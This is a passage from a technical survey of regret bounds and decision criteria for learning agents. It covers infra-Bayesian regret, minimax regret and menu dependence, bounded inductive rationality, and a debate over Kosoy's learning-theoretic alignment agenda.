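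There are infinitely many settings, and drivers may suddenly change their behaviour when a red light exceeds some length. The standard methods for large sets of actions assume that similar actions bring similar rewards, or that rewards follow some other simple rule, so they do not apply here. Kosoy's algorithm still has regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, against the setting with the highest reward under its worst division of trips.

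The algorithm is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about what each one leaves unspecified. Among the hypotheses it has not ruled out, it selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the average outcome rules out a substantial part of the class. If the average reward stays below the guaranteed value, the outcomes will eventually contradict the hypothesis. The regret bound depends on the number of parameters in the hypotheses and the geometry of the credal sets, not on the number of actions.

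It also requires hypotheses in the form of equations, such as "the expected number of leisure trips is 0.6". Inequalities can be much harder to learn. Suppose an outcome is a point in a ball of $D$ dimensions, and each hypothesis states that the average outcome lies on one side of some plane. The adversary can answer most actions with the worst possible outcome, and the agent then learns only that its action was far from the right one. Kosoy proved, using hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to this form, that the regret can be of order $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$. For $D = 11$ that is $T^{0.8}$, and the exponent approaches one as $D$ grows. The inequality in the example with arms A and B caused no difficulty because there were only two arms to try.

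### Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy give bounds for arbitrary classes of partial hypotheses. In each round, the agent chooses an action, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1 that is a known function of the action and the observation. An action can also be a policy for a whole episode, in which case the observation is everything that happens in the episode.

Their measure of difficulty is the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. It extends a measure that Foster and colleagues developed for ordinary models. Suppose the agent has an estimate $\bar M$ that gives one outcome distribution for each action. Let $f^{\bar M}(a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ under the estimate, and $V_M$ the guaranteed value of hypothesis $M$. The coefficient for $\bar M$ is

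$$\min_p \max_w \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[V_M - f^{\bar M}(a)\big] \;:\; \mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\bar M(a) \to M(a))\big] \leq \varepsilon^2 \Big\}$$

Here $p$ is a probability distribution over actions, and $w$ gives the hypotheses weights that add up to at most one. $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, from the estimated distribution to the nearest one in the credal set $M(a)$. It is zero if $M$ allows the estimate. The coefficient is large if the value guaranteed under some hypothesis is much more than the agent can expect to earn, while the agent's actions would reveal little about whether that hypothesis is true. The word "fuzzy" refers to the weights, which let a hypothesis at twice the allowed squared distance have a weight of one half.

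The agent needs a good estimate in every round, and Appel and Kosoy obtain one from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's predictions whenever they conflict with the hypothesis's credal sets. The bettor for a true hypothesis profits if the conflict is large. The bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever, and the market's errors stay limited. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared distances from the market's predictions to a true hypothesis add up to at most about 14.5 over any number of rounds, with probability at least 99.9%.

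The market also needs a pessimist, which bets that rewards will be lower than predicted. Suppose a true hypothesis puts an arm's reward at 0.7 or more, the actual reward is 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, so the hypothesis gives no reason to bet against it, but the agent will overestimate its reward. The pessimist's bets keep the total overestimate to order $\sqrt T$.

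Let $\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)$ be the coefficient for the least favourable estimate. Apart from estimation error, the regret is at most of order $T\,\mathrm{dec}(1/\sqrt T)$. The lower bound is weaker, as the table shows for three cases, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| $\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)$ shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | none |
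| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

Despite the gap, the two bounds together determine whether regret can grow like a power of $T$ with exponent below one. This is possible if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and good enough estimates are available, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$.

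For hypotheses in the form of equations, Appel and Kosoy keep the $\sqrt T$ rate and improve the dependence on the number of parameters from quadratic to linear. For episodes with $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the adversary chooses each transition from a credal set, they obtain regret of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\, T}$$

up to logarithmic factors, if the rewards in an episode are suitably bounded. With 10 states, two actions and 20 steps, the average regret falls to 0.1 after about 80 million episodes, ignoring constants. Against the best fixed policy in hindsight, Wang and colleagues' bound for changing transitions said nothing until about $10^{26}$ episodes. Appel and Kosoy choose the lower standard partly to avoid this exponential cost.

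The bounds concern only the amount of data. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the $\sqrt T$ rate. Such an algorithm exists when the player can see the opponent's moves, but here the "opponent" is usually an unmodelled part of the world whose moves the agent cannot see.

### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working agent for problems without states. The agent's belief is a finite set of probability distributions, each with a scale factor and an offset. To value a policy, the agent computes the scaled expected reward plus the offset for each distribution and takes the lowest result.

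After an observation, the agent adds to each distribution's offset the reward that the distribution would have brought in the cases that did not occur. If it instead updated each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, it might abandon the plan that had the best worst case at the start. With only one distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four test bandits.

In another test, the chance of a reward could be from 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and from 0.4 to 0.8 for the second, and it could change in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a reward. Measured against the better arm, its regret is at most 0.3 per round, while an agent that always plays the first arm can have a regret of 0.5. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme case, and some of them chose the first arm. Aryal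 and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this test, and would stay with the second arm even if the first kept rewarding it more often.

The most informative test used a bandit with two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm occasionally gives a reward of −1,000, so it yields an average of 9.6 less reward per pull than the other arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probabilities to the safe and risky worlds and planned for the worse case. The table compares its results with those of Bayesian agents that maximized expected reward.

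| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the dangerous arm once in 100 rounds, while the Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent played the worse arm almost all the time.

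The advantage depends on a very inaccurate prior. A Bayesian that knows which arm looks better still avoids it unless it thinks the chance of a risky world is below 4%, because at 4% the expected loss (0.04 times the average loss of 10) equals the 0.4 that the arm otherwise gains. Both agents had the true world among their hypotheses, so this experiment tests a bad prior, not a missing environment. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' regret bounds are still linear.

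### When the world is better than promised

When the environment is more favorable than the agent's hypotheses predict, the guarantee does not require the agent to do any better. The main criticisms of the theory come from this limitation.

In an earlier example, a policy had low regret in every bandit but played the inferior action Y for as long as the observations ran 0, 1, 0, 1. This policy does not have low infra-Bayesian regret if the class contains the hypothesis that anything may happen. Under that hypothesis, action X still guarantees a loss of 0, but an adversary can produce this pattern of observations and make the policy lose 1 in every round.

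The policy becomes acceptable again if the observations carry larger losses. Suppose an observation of 1 carries a loss of 10, and every hypothesis sets the same limits on the observations after either action. If the adversary can choose the observations freely, it does the most harm by always producing a 1, so the agent loses 10 per round. If the adversary kept up the pattern instead, the agent would lose only 6 per round on average, 5 from the observations and 1 from playing Y. If the adversary's choice is limited, the pattern soon breaks. The policy therefore has low regret for every hypothesis, yet in a world that alternates it loses an average of 6 per round when it could lose 5.

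A larger class of hypotheses can rule out this flaw even if none of them describes the sequence completely. No finite-state model predicts the earlier sequence, which has a 1 in every square-free round, but a partial hypothesis can specify a 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the other rounds open. The adversary can then cause an average loss of 6.67 by producing a 1 in all of those. If a policy plays Y whenever it sees the square-free sequence, the adversary can produce that sequence and raise the loss to 7.08, so the policy has a regret of about 0.41 per round. The hypothesis only has to predict enough of the good observations that the rest are worth less to the agent than the loss from its mistake.

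Without such a hypothesis, the agent has no guidance when things go unexpectedly well. The critic gives the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove always burns and expects the rest of the world to be as bad as possible. When the rain stops, the agent assumes this is a trick to make it touch the stove. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The day is now better than it can explain with any of its hypotheses, even as a trick, so its guarantee no longer prevents it from touching the stove.

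The same thing happens in a simpler case. Suppose observation $p$ incurs no loss and observation $q$ a loss of 1, while action $a$ incurs no loss and action $b$ a loss of 0.1. If the agent knows nothing about the observations, the worst case is an endless run of $q$. A policy that plays $b$ only after seeing $p$ adds no loss in that case, because $p$ never appears, so by this standard it is as good as always playing $a$. Yet it may repeatedly incur an avoidable loss of 0.1 in an environment where $p$ does appear.

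The regret bound permits the behaviour in the story but does not require it. A natural algorithm follows the best policy of some plausible hypothesis, so it would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis recommended it. A weaker reply is that every learning agent must explore, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish. The critic answers that this agent has already burned itself many times, and that only the weather has changed.

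The defender also proposed a stricter standard, under which the agent must converge to a policy that remains optimal when a little noise makes every observation possible. This excludes playing $b$ after $p$ under total ignorance. But the defender soon withdrew the proposal, because a broad hypothesis and a more specific one can both be true, and there might be no single policy that is optimal for both. The defender tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be able to rule out some hidden benefit of touching the stove.

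External regret avoids the problem as long as the agent's actions do not affect the weather. It then compares the agent with the policy "never touch the stove" under the weather that actually occurred. If the agent has sublinear regret, the share of rounds in which it touches the stove must tend to zero, even if the weather is good.

Another proposal is to include hypotheses that also limit how bad everything else can be, such as "the stove burns, and other events cause a loss of at most 0.3 per round on average". *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* objects that the period for this average is hard to specify. A world with longer and longer runs of good and bad events will violate the limit for any fixed period, such as 100 rounds. If the average covers the agent's whole life, the hypothesis has to mention the length of that life, which changes what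 it means to learn. A hypothesis could then state that stoves turn things to gold once they have burned the agent a number of times equal to half the rounds in its life. The agent could test this only by spending half its life touching stoves.

### Probability that the universal mixture loses

Credal sets also appear in the theory of AIXI, whose universal mixture loses some probability whenever a program stops producing output. In their work on value under ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter consider two interpretations of the missing probability. It may be the chance that the interaction ends, which other authors have called the agent's death, or it may represent the agent's complete ignorance of how the history continues.

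Under the second interpretation, the defective mixture $\nu$ stands for a credal set. The set contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does, so the missing amount may go to any continuation. For a total reward $f$ that is never negative, the worst-case value over this set equals the Choquet integral

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(f \geq b)\, db$$

where $\nu(f \geq b)$ is the probability that $\nu$ guarantees for a total reward of at least $b$. For an ordinary probability distribution, this is the usual expected value.

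The difference matters in one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples. The agent chooses action 1 or 2 in every round and receives a reward equal to the action's number. After action 2, the environment stops with probability one half before giving the reward. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2. The reward in round $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, so always playing 1 has a value of 1 under both interpretations.

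If stopping is death, always playing 2 is worth less. The agent receives the reward in round $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, so the value is

$$\sum_{t \geq 1} 2 \cdot 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}$$

If stopping means ignorance, every later reward is at least 1. An agent that has received $n$ rewards of 2 is sure of a total of at least $2 - 2^{-n}$, and it gets that far with probability $2^{-n}$. The guaranteed probability of reaching a total of $b$ is therefore 1 for $b$ up to 1, then 1/2 up to 3/2, then 1/4 up to 7/4, and so on. The Choquet integral is

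$$1 + \frac12\cdot\frac12 + \frac14\cdot\frac14 + \dots = \frac43$$

So an agent that interprets the missing probability as death prefers action 1, and one that interprets it as ignorance prefers action 2. If a reward of 0 were also possible, the worst continuation would give a reward of 0, and always playing 2 would have value 2/3 under both interpretations.

Wyeth and Hutter prove more generally that the Choquet integral equals AIXI's usual value if all rewards are non-negative and 0 is among them. With negative rewards the two differ, because death has value 0, which can be better than living on, while ignorance has the value of the worst possible future.

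The Choquet integral also applies to goals other than a sum of rewards. If an algorithm can approximate both the mixture and a continuous, non-negative utility from below, then an algorithm can also approximate the best achievable value from below. The usual value under the death interpretation does not in general have this property if rewards can be negative.

Wyeth and Hutter leave open which interpretation is right. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's actual chance of dying. They also note that ignorance alone does not justify planning for the worst case, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

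## What regret implies for defining an agent's value

A Bayesian agent can use a value function to rank policies before it starts and to rank actions after any history. If the agent has a prior, it can also use regret for this, but the rankings are the same as those from Bayes value. Without a prior, a regret guarantee does not determine most of the agent's choices. Minimax regret selects a policy, but the selection can change when the agent gets an extra option that it will not use.

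### Average regret under a prior

The regret of a policy $\pi$ against the best policy for environment $\nu$ is $V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi$. Since the mixture value $V_\xi^\pi$ is the weighted average of the values $V_\nu^\pi$, averaging the regret over the prior gives

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu \big(V_\nu^* - V_\nu^\pi\big) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^* \;-\; V_\xi^\pi$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The policy with the lowest average regret therefore has the highest Bayes value, and the gap between any two policies is the same size on both scales. On the first toss of the coin example, guessing tails is worth 0.56 points under the mixture and guessing heads is worth 0.44. Someone who knew the coin would expect 0.8, so the average regret is 0.24 for tails and 0.36 for heads.

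The equivalence holds only with a single prior. Lim and Park (2026) point out in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that with several priors, the first term differs from one prior to the next. Worst-case value and worst-case regret over a set of priors can then select different policies.

A regret-based definition of value also needs a benchmark that does not depend on the agent's behaviour. External regret has no such benchmark, so it can rank policies differently from value even when the agent knows the environment. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection had no external regret but lost nearly twice as much as constant cooperation.

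Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where the least regret brings the least reward. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. If the agent takes option 1 with probability $p$, option 1 pays $1/4 + p/2$ and option 2 pays $p/4$ more. The agent's expected reward is

$$\frac14 + \frac p2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{4}$$

which rises from 1/4 at $p = 0$ to 3/4 at $p = 1$. Whenever the agent takes option 1, it forgoes the extra $p/4$, so its expected regret is $p^2/4$. This is lowest at $p = 0$, where the reward is lowest too.

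Even when regret and value rank policies identically, the amount of regret depends on how the designer divides the uncertainty. In the heaven-and-hell example, with equal weights on the two environments, every policy has an average regret of one half per round. The designer could describe the same beliefs as a single environment, in which a hidden coin toss decides at the start which action leads to heaven. The mixture is unchanged, and every policy is still worth half a point per round. But the best policy for this single environment also gets only half a point, so regret is zero and neither action is a trap. Regret measures only the reward lost by not knowing which hypothesis is true, because chance within a hypothesis affects the comparator as much as the agent.

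### What a bound leaves undecided

Most guarantees in learning theory use no prior and give an upper bound on regret. Many policies satisfy any given bound. With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, Hedge's regret is at most 34 at the best fixed learning rate. Suppose the designer requires only a regret of at most 48, which Hedge guarantees with a gradually decreasing rate. The fixed-rate version would still meet this target if it followed the worst expert in any 14 rounds, since each of those rounds adds at most 1 to its loss. Those rounds could be the first 14, the last 14, or ones that follow some particular history. The bound therefore does not rank the experts at any one point.

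Bayes value is stricter, because after every history with positive probability under the mixture, only the actions with the highest expected future reward are optimal.

Asymptotic guarantees constrain behaviour even less. If a policy has sublinear regret and actions have no lasting effects, an agent can do anything for the first billion rounds, follow that policy afterwards, and still have sublinear regret. The first billion rounds add at most a billion to its regret, which becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds as that number grows. No finite record of behaviour can therefore show that an agent lacks the guarantee. Yet if the agent discounts future rewards, those early rounds can carry almost all the weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 1,000 rounds carry more than 99.99% of it.

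Kosoy avoids part of this problem by letting the discount factor approach one, instead of fixing it and letting time pass. The share of total value that the agent loses must then go to zero as its horizon grows. But an actual agent has one discount factor, and the limit doesn't restrict how much the agent loses at that factor. Only a bound with explicit constants restricts what an agent does within its lifetime, and such a bound may be far too large to help. The bound for Follow or Explore was uninformative for about $10^{66}$ rounds, even against a 10-bit program.

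### Minimax regret and the menu

An agent without a prior can choose the policy whose largest regret in any environment is smallest. Savage discussed this rule, minimax regret, in 1951. A well-known peculiarity of the rule is that adding an option can change its choice between two others. Suppose there are two possible states of the world, and option A yields 10 in the first and 0 in the second, while B yields 4 and 5. The largest regret is 5 for A and 6 for B, so the rule selects A. If we add option C, which yields 0 and 12, the largest regret becomes 12 for A and 7 for B, and is 10 for C, so the rule selects B.

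| Option | Payoffs | Largest regret, only A and B available | Largest regret, all three available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0, 12 | not available | 10 |

An agent that uses minimax regret can choose A when its only options are A and B, but switch to B when C is added. Chernoff objected to this in 1954. It violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding an option should not change the choice unless the agent takes the new option.

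Expected payoff satisfies this condition. If the first state has probability $q$, A has a higher expected payoff than B whenever $q$ exceeds 5/11, whatever other options are available. Worst-case payoff, the standard used with credal sets, also satisfies the condition and favours B with or without C. When C is available, minimax regret selects B, but B does not maximize expected payoff for any $q$, because it beats A only if $q$ is below 5/11 and beats C only if $q$ is above 7/11.

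If the agent can randomise, this last oddity disappears, but its choice still depends on the menu. It takes A with probability 6/11 and B with probability 5/11 from the first menu. From the second, it takes A with probability 5/11 and C with probability 6/11, and never takes B.

This is easy to exploit. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) proved that adding a suitable decoy can make any option the minimax-regret choice, provided that option is strictly the best in at least one state. The decoy does even better in that state and badly in all the others, as C does here. They warn that this matters when a planner chooses among projects from competing firms. Britain's National Grid, for example, has used minimax regret to help decide which network projects to start.

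Comparing options in pairs doesn't produce a consistent ranking either. Suppose three options have payoffs (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) across three states. The first beats the second by 2 in one state and loses by 1 in the other two, so an agent that minimises its maximum regret prefers the first. For the same reason, it prefers the second to the third and the third to the first. No assignment of values to the options can reproduce this cycle. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) therefore describes regret minimisers by a choice function, which specifies what an agent would choose from each menu, instead of a preference order.

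Anderson and Zachary also proved that a regret-based rule avoids menu dependence only if it is Bayesian. Their theorem covers any rule that minimises a continuous, non-decreasing function of an option's regrets in the different states, when there are at least three options. In the proof, they change the third option in a way that raises the regrets of the first two by the same amount in one state. If such changes never affect the preference between the first two, the function must rank options by a weighted sum of their regrets. The weights act as probabilities, and minimising average regret under them is the same as maximising expected payoff.

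### Minimax regret after new evidence

Minimax regret selects a complete plan in advance, and there is no standard way to apply it again once data arrive. In an example from Lim and Park, a fair coin toss assigns each of 1,100 people to one of two treatments. The minimax-regret rule in effect gives a treatment one point for each of its own successes and one for each failure of the other treatment, and picks the one with more points. Suppose treatment 0 works for 550 of 1,000 people and treatment 1 works for 99 of 100. The rule picks treatment 0, by 551 points to 549, even though its success rate is 55% and treatment 1's is 99%.

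Fair coin tosses would practically never split 1,100 people so unevenly, so the rule can make this mistake with almost no increase in its expected regret. But Lim and Park also found less extreme conflicts in simulations with 1,000 people. The rule had a noticeable probability of picking treatment 0 where an ordinary significance test favoured treatment 1, especially when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

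The minimax-regret rule is Bayes-optimal for a "least favourable" prior, the one that nature would choose in a game against the agent. A Bayesian with this prior would have no reason to depart from the plan after seeing the data. However, Lim and Park proved that every least favourable prior in this example assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by one exact amount, about 2.3 percentage points. Updating cannot correct such a prior, even though the difference estimated from the data is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. The prior also does not represent what the agent believes about the world, because it depends on which options are available.

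Lim and Park propose applying the worst case separately after each possible set of data, then averaging the results over a probability distribution for the data. The agent then has no reason to abandon its plan, but it needs part of the prior that minimax regret was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Reasons to accept menu dependence

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) discuss an example by Luce and Raiffa in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*. A diner orders chicken when the only other dish is steak tartare, but orders the steak tartare when frogs' legs are also on the menu. These choices are sensible if frogs' legs are a sign of a good kitchen.

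But the example doesn't justify minimax regret, because the menu in that example provides information, and a Bayesian who updated on it would make the same choices. In the example with A, B and C, the new option provides no information about which state is true.

A better defence is that C changes what the agent stands to miss. Without C, an agent that takes A can fall at most 5 short of the best available option, but with C it can fall 12 short. This matters to a planner whom others will judge in hindsight, and an agent that has no probabilities cannot dismiss the second state as unlikely. *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (Stoye, 2011) uses this connection to define ambiguity by behaviour, so that an agent perceives ambiguity where its choices violate the independence condition. Anderson and Zachary's theorem fits this definition, since a regret-based rule that always satisfies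 the condition acts on definite probabilities.

Minimax regret can also work better than minimising the worst-case cost, which likewise needs no probabilities. If one scenario is a disaster whatever the planner does, the worst-case rule depends only on that scenario, even if the planner's choice hardly affects its cost. Regret subtracts the unavoidable part of the cost in each scenario. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios and costs between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 for the worst-case rule and 0.329 for minimax regret, which is only slightly above the 0.325 that a planner would average by knowing the probabilities and minimising expected cost.

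An agent can also avoid some reversals of preference over time. If it learns nothing new, it will stick to its plan as long as it continues to include forgone opportunities in its menu. This doesn't solve the problem in the treatment example, where the agent does learn something.

### Promises instead of comparisons

The theory of bounded inductive rationality does without comparisons to what would have happened otherwise. Oesterheld and colleagues define a reward only for the option the agent takes. In round $t$, the agent chooses an option and gives an estimate $\alpha_t$ of the reward $r_t$ it will receive. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward $h_t$. All these numbers lie between 0 and 1. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if $h_t > \alpha_t$, and it can test the hypothesis only by taking the recommended option. The criterion has two parts:

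1. The agent does not overestimate its rewards in the long run. For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the average of $\alpha_t - r_t$ over the first $T$ rounds is eventually at most $\varepsilon$.
2. The agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often only if its tests justify this. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of $r_t - h_t$ over its tests so far, must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

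Oesterheld and colleagues want the criterion to apply to agents that cannot work out every consequence of what they know. Suppose in round $t$ one option pays the $2^t$-th binary digit of $\pi$ and the other pays a known amount $x_t$. A perfect Bayesian would calculate the digit, but this soon becomes infeasible. If the digits look random to the agent, it should choose the digit when $x_t$ is below 1/2 and the known amount when $x_t$ is above 1/2.

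Two hypotheses are enough to establish this behaviour. The first always recommends the known amount and promises $x_t$. Its record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least $x_t$. The second recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2. It earns more than it promises on average, so the agent's estimates must also reach nearly 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of 1/2 and $x_t$ on average. If $x_t$ alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent must average 0.6 per round, which it can do only by almost always choosing correctly.

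The general theorems use the same argument. If the agent can efficiently identify an option that always gives a reward of at least a computable amount $L_t$, its average reward eventually reaches the average of $L_t$. The same holds for an option whose rewards look random to the agent and have computable means. However, an agent that meets the criterion must compute more than its hypotheses can. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could simulate the agent, always recommend an option the agent doesn't take, and predict a reward of 1 for it. The agent would fail the criterion because it would repeatedly reject this hypothesis without ever testing it.

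The promises are meant to prevent unfair tests. An agent that judged strategies only by their average rewards might rank a bad strategy above a good one if it tested the good one when all the options were poor and the bad one when they were rich. A hypothesis that promises less when the options are poor still delivers what it promised, even though the rewards are low.

The criterion permits different allowance schedules in the auction that produces such agents, and the choice strongly affects how fast they learn. In each round $n$, the $i$-th hypothesis gets an allowance to bid with, and the agent's total overestimation is never more than the sum of these allowances. With an allowance of $1/(n i^2)$, that sum is about 24 over a million rounds. But if the winning bid is steady at 0.5 and the tenth hypothesis can earn 0.8, that hypothesis needs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds to save enough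 to win. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\, i^2)$, it needs only about 660 rounds, but the bound on overestimation rises to about 3,300 over a million rounds, or 0.3% per round.

The criterion also permits very different outcomes in games. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that two suitably designed agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it could guarantee with a fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma, let the rewards be 3/4 each for mutual cooperation, 1/4 each for mutual defection, 1 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. The agents can cooperate nearly always and estimate 1/2. A hypothesis that recommends defection and promises 1 is tested only in rare rounds when the other agent also defects, so it earns 1/4 and repeatedly falls short of its promise. But two agents that defect in nearly all rounds can also meet the criterion,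 because it guarantees each player only 1/4.

The criterion therefore cannot replace a value function. The agent only has to estimate the reward of the option it takes, and it ignores how its choice affects later decisions. The criterion also applies only in the limit, so it does not restrict behaviour over any finite period. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could make the agent's estimates coherent with one another.

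### Should a good agent have a regret bound?

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is a research programme that seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents as a basis for AI alignment. Kosoy expects that a suitable regret bound could define intelligence. AIXI has the highest expected reward under its prior by construction, but it may do badly in any particular world. Kosoy thinks an intelligent agent should do well in all or most worlds of some broad class.

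A critic of the agenda would look for the right prior and maximise expected value under it, rather than seek a guarantee over a broad class of environments. In the heaven and hell example, any class with a regret bound must exclude at least one of the two environments, even though the agent may have no grounds for excluding either. A Bayesian agent can keep both and accept an even chance of failure.

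The critic also considers agents with such guarantees dangerous. Suppose an agent uses Thompson sampling and assigns 5% probability to a hypothesis under which some catastrophic act is beneficial. If no evidence changes this probability, the agent will more likely than not commit the act within 14 draws. Kosoy replies that the agent could first discard hypotheses under which its cautious initial policy loses value quickly, but does not work out a rule for doing so.

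Kosoy gives two reasons for not settling for Bayes-optimality. First, Thompson sampling comes close to Bayes-optimal value with a feasible amount of computation for small classes without traps, but with traps even approximating that value is intractable in general. Second, humans evolved their intelligence in a limited range of prehistoric environments, yet used it to reach the Moon. This is easier to explain if intelligence works in most worlds than if it works only on average. A Bayesian agent with a simple prior may also be paranoid, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior. It might never raise its left arm because it finds it plausible that doing so leads to hell.

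The critic answers that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that suit our world, so an animal's prior need not work anywhere else. But the critic grants that Bayesian theory alone cannot explain why any simple prior does well here.

Kosoy suggests that our world may be favourable to learners, because it is hard for one person or a small group to lead all of humanity into a trap, and because people may usually learn enough from one layer of reality to explore the next safely. A designer could build this optimism into the prior by giving more weight to environments in which an agent that makes some errors still does well. The critic calls this a hack, because the agent would expect things to go well in general instead of working out from specific knowledge which actions are safe. The critic also doubts that our world is this favourable, since people cannot learn to avoid nuclear war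 by trial and error and have to think ahead.

For a given prior, the policy with the lowest average regret is also the one with the highest value, so the two criteria disagree less than they seem to. The amount of regret is still a useful test of the prior. If the Bayes-optimal policy has an average regret of 0.01 per round, environments in which its regret exceeds 0.1 have a combined weight of at most 10%. The policy therefore does nearly as well as possible in most of the environments the agent considers likely. If the lowest average regret is large, as in the heaven and hell example, the agent can still maximise its expected value, but whether it does well is largely luck.

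This test has the weakness shown by the hidden coin, which is that a designer can reduce regret by merging hypotheses without changing the agent's beliefs or behaviour. Kosoy raises this difficulty and another about favourable worlds. Assuming that people will always know enough to avoid a trap by the time they reach it may amount to no more than assuming that their prior allows low regret.
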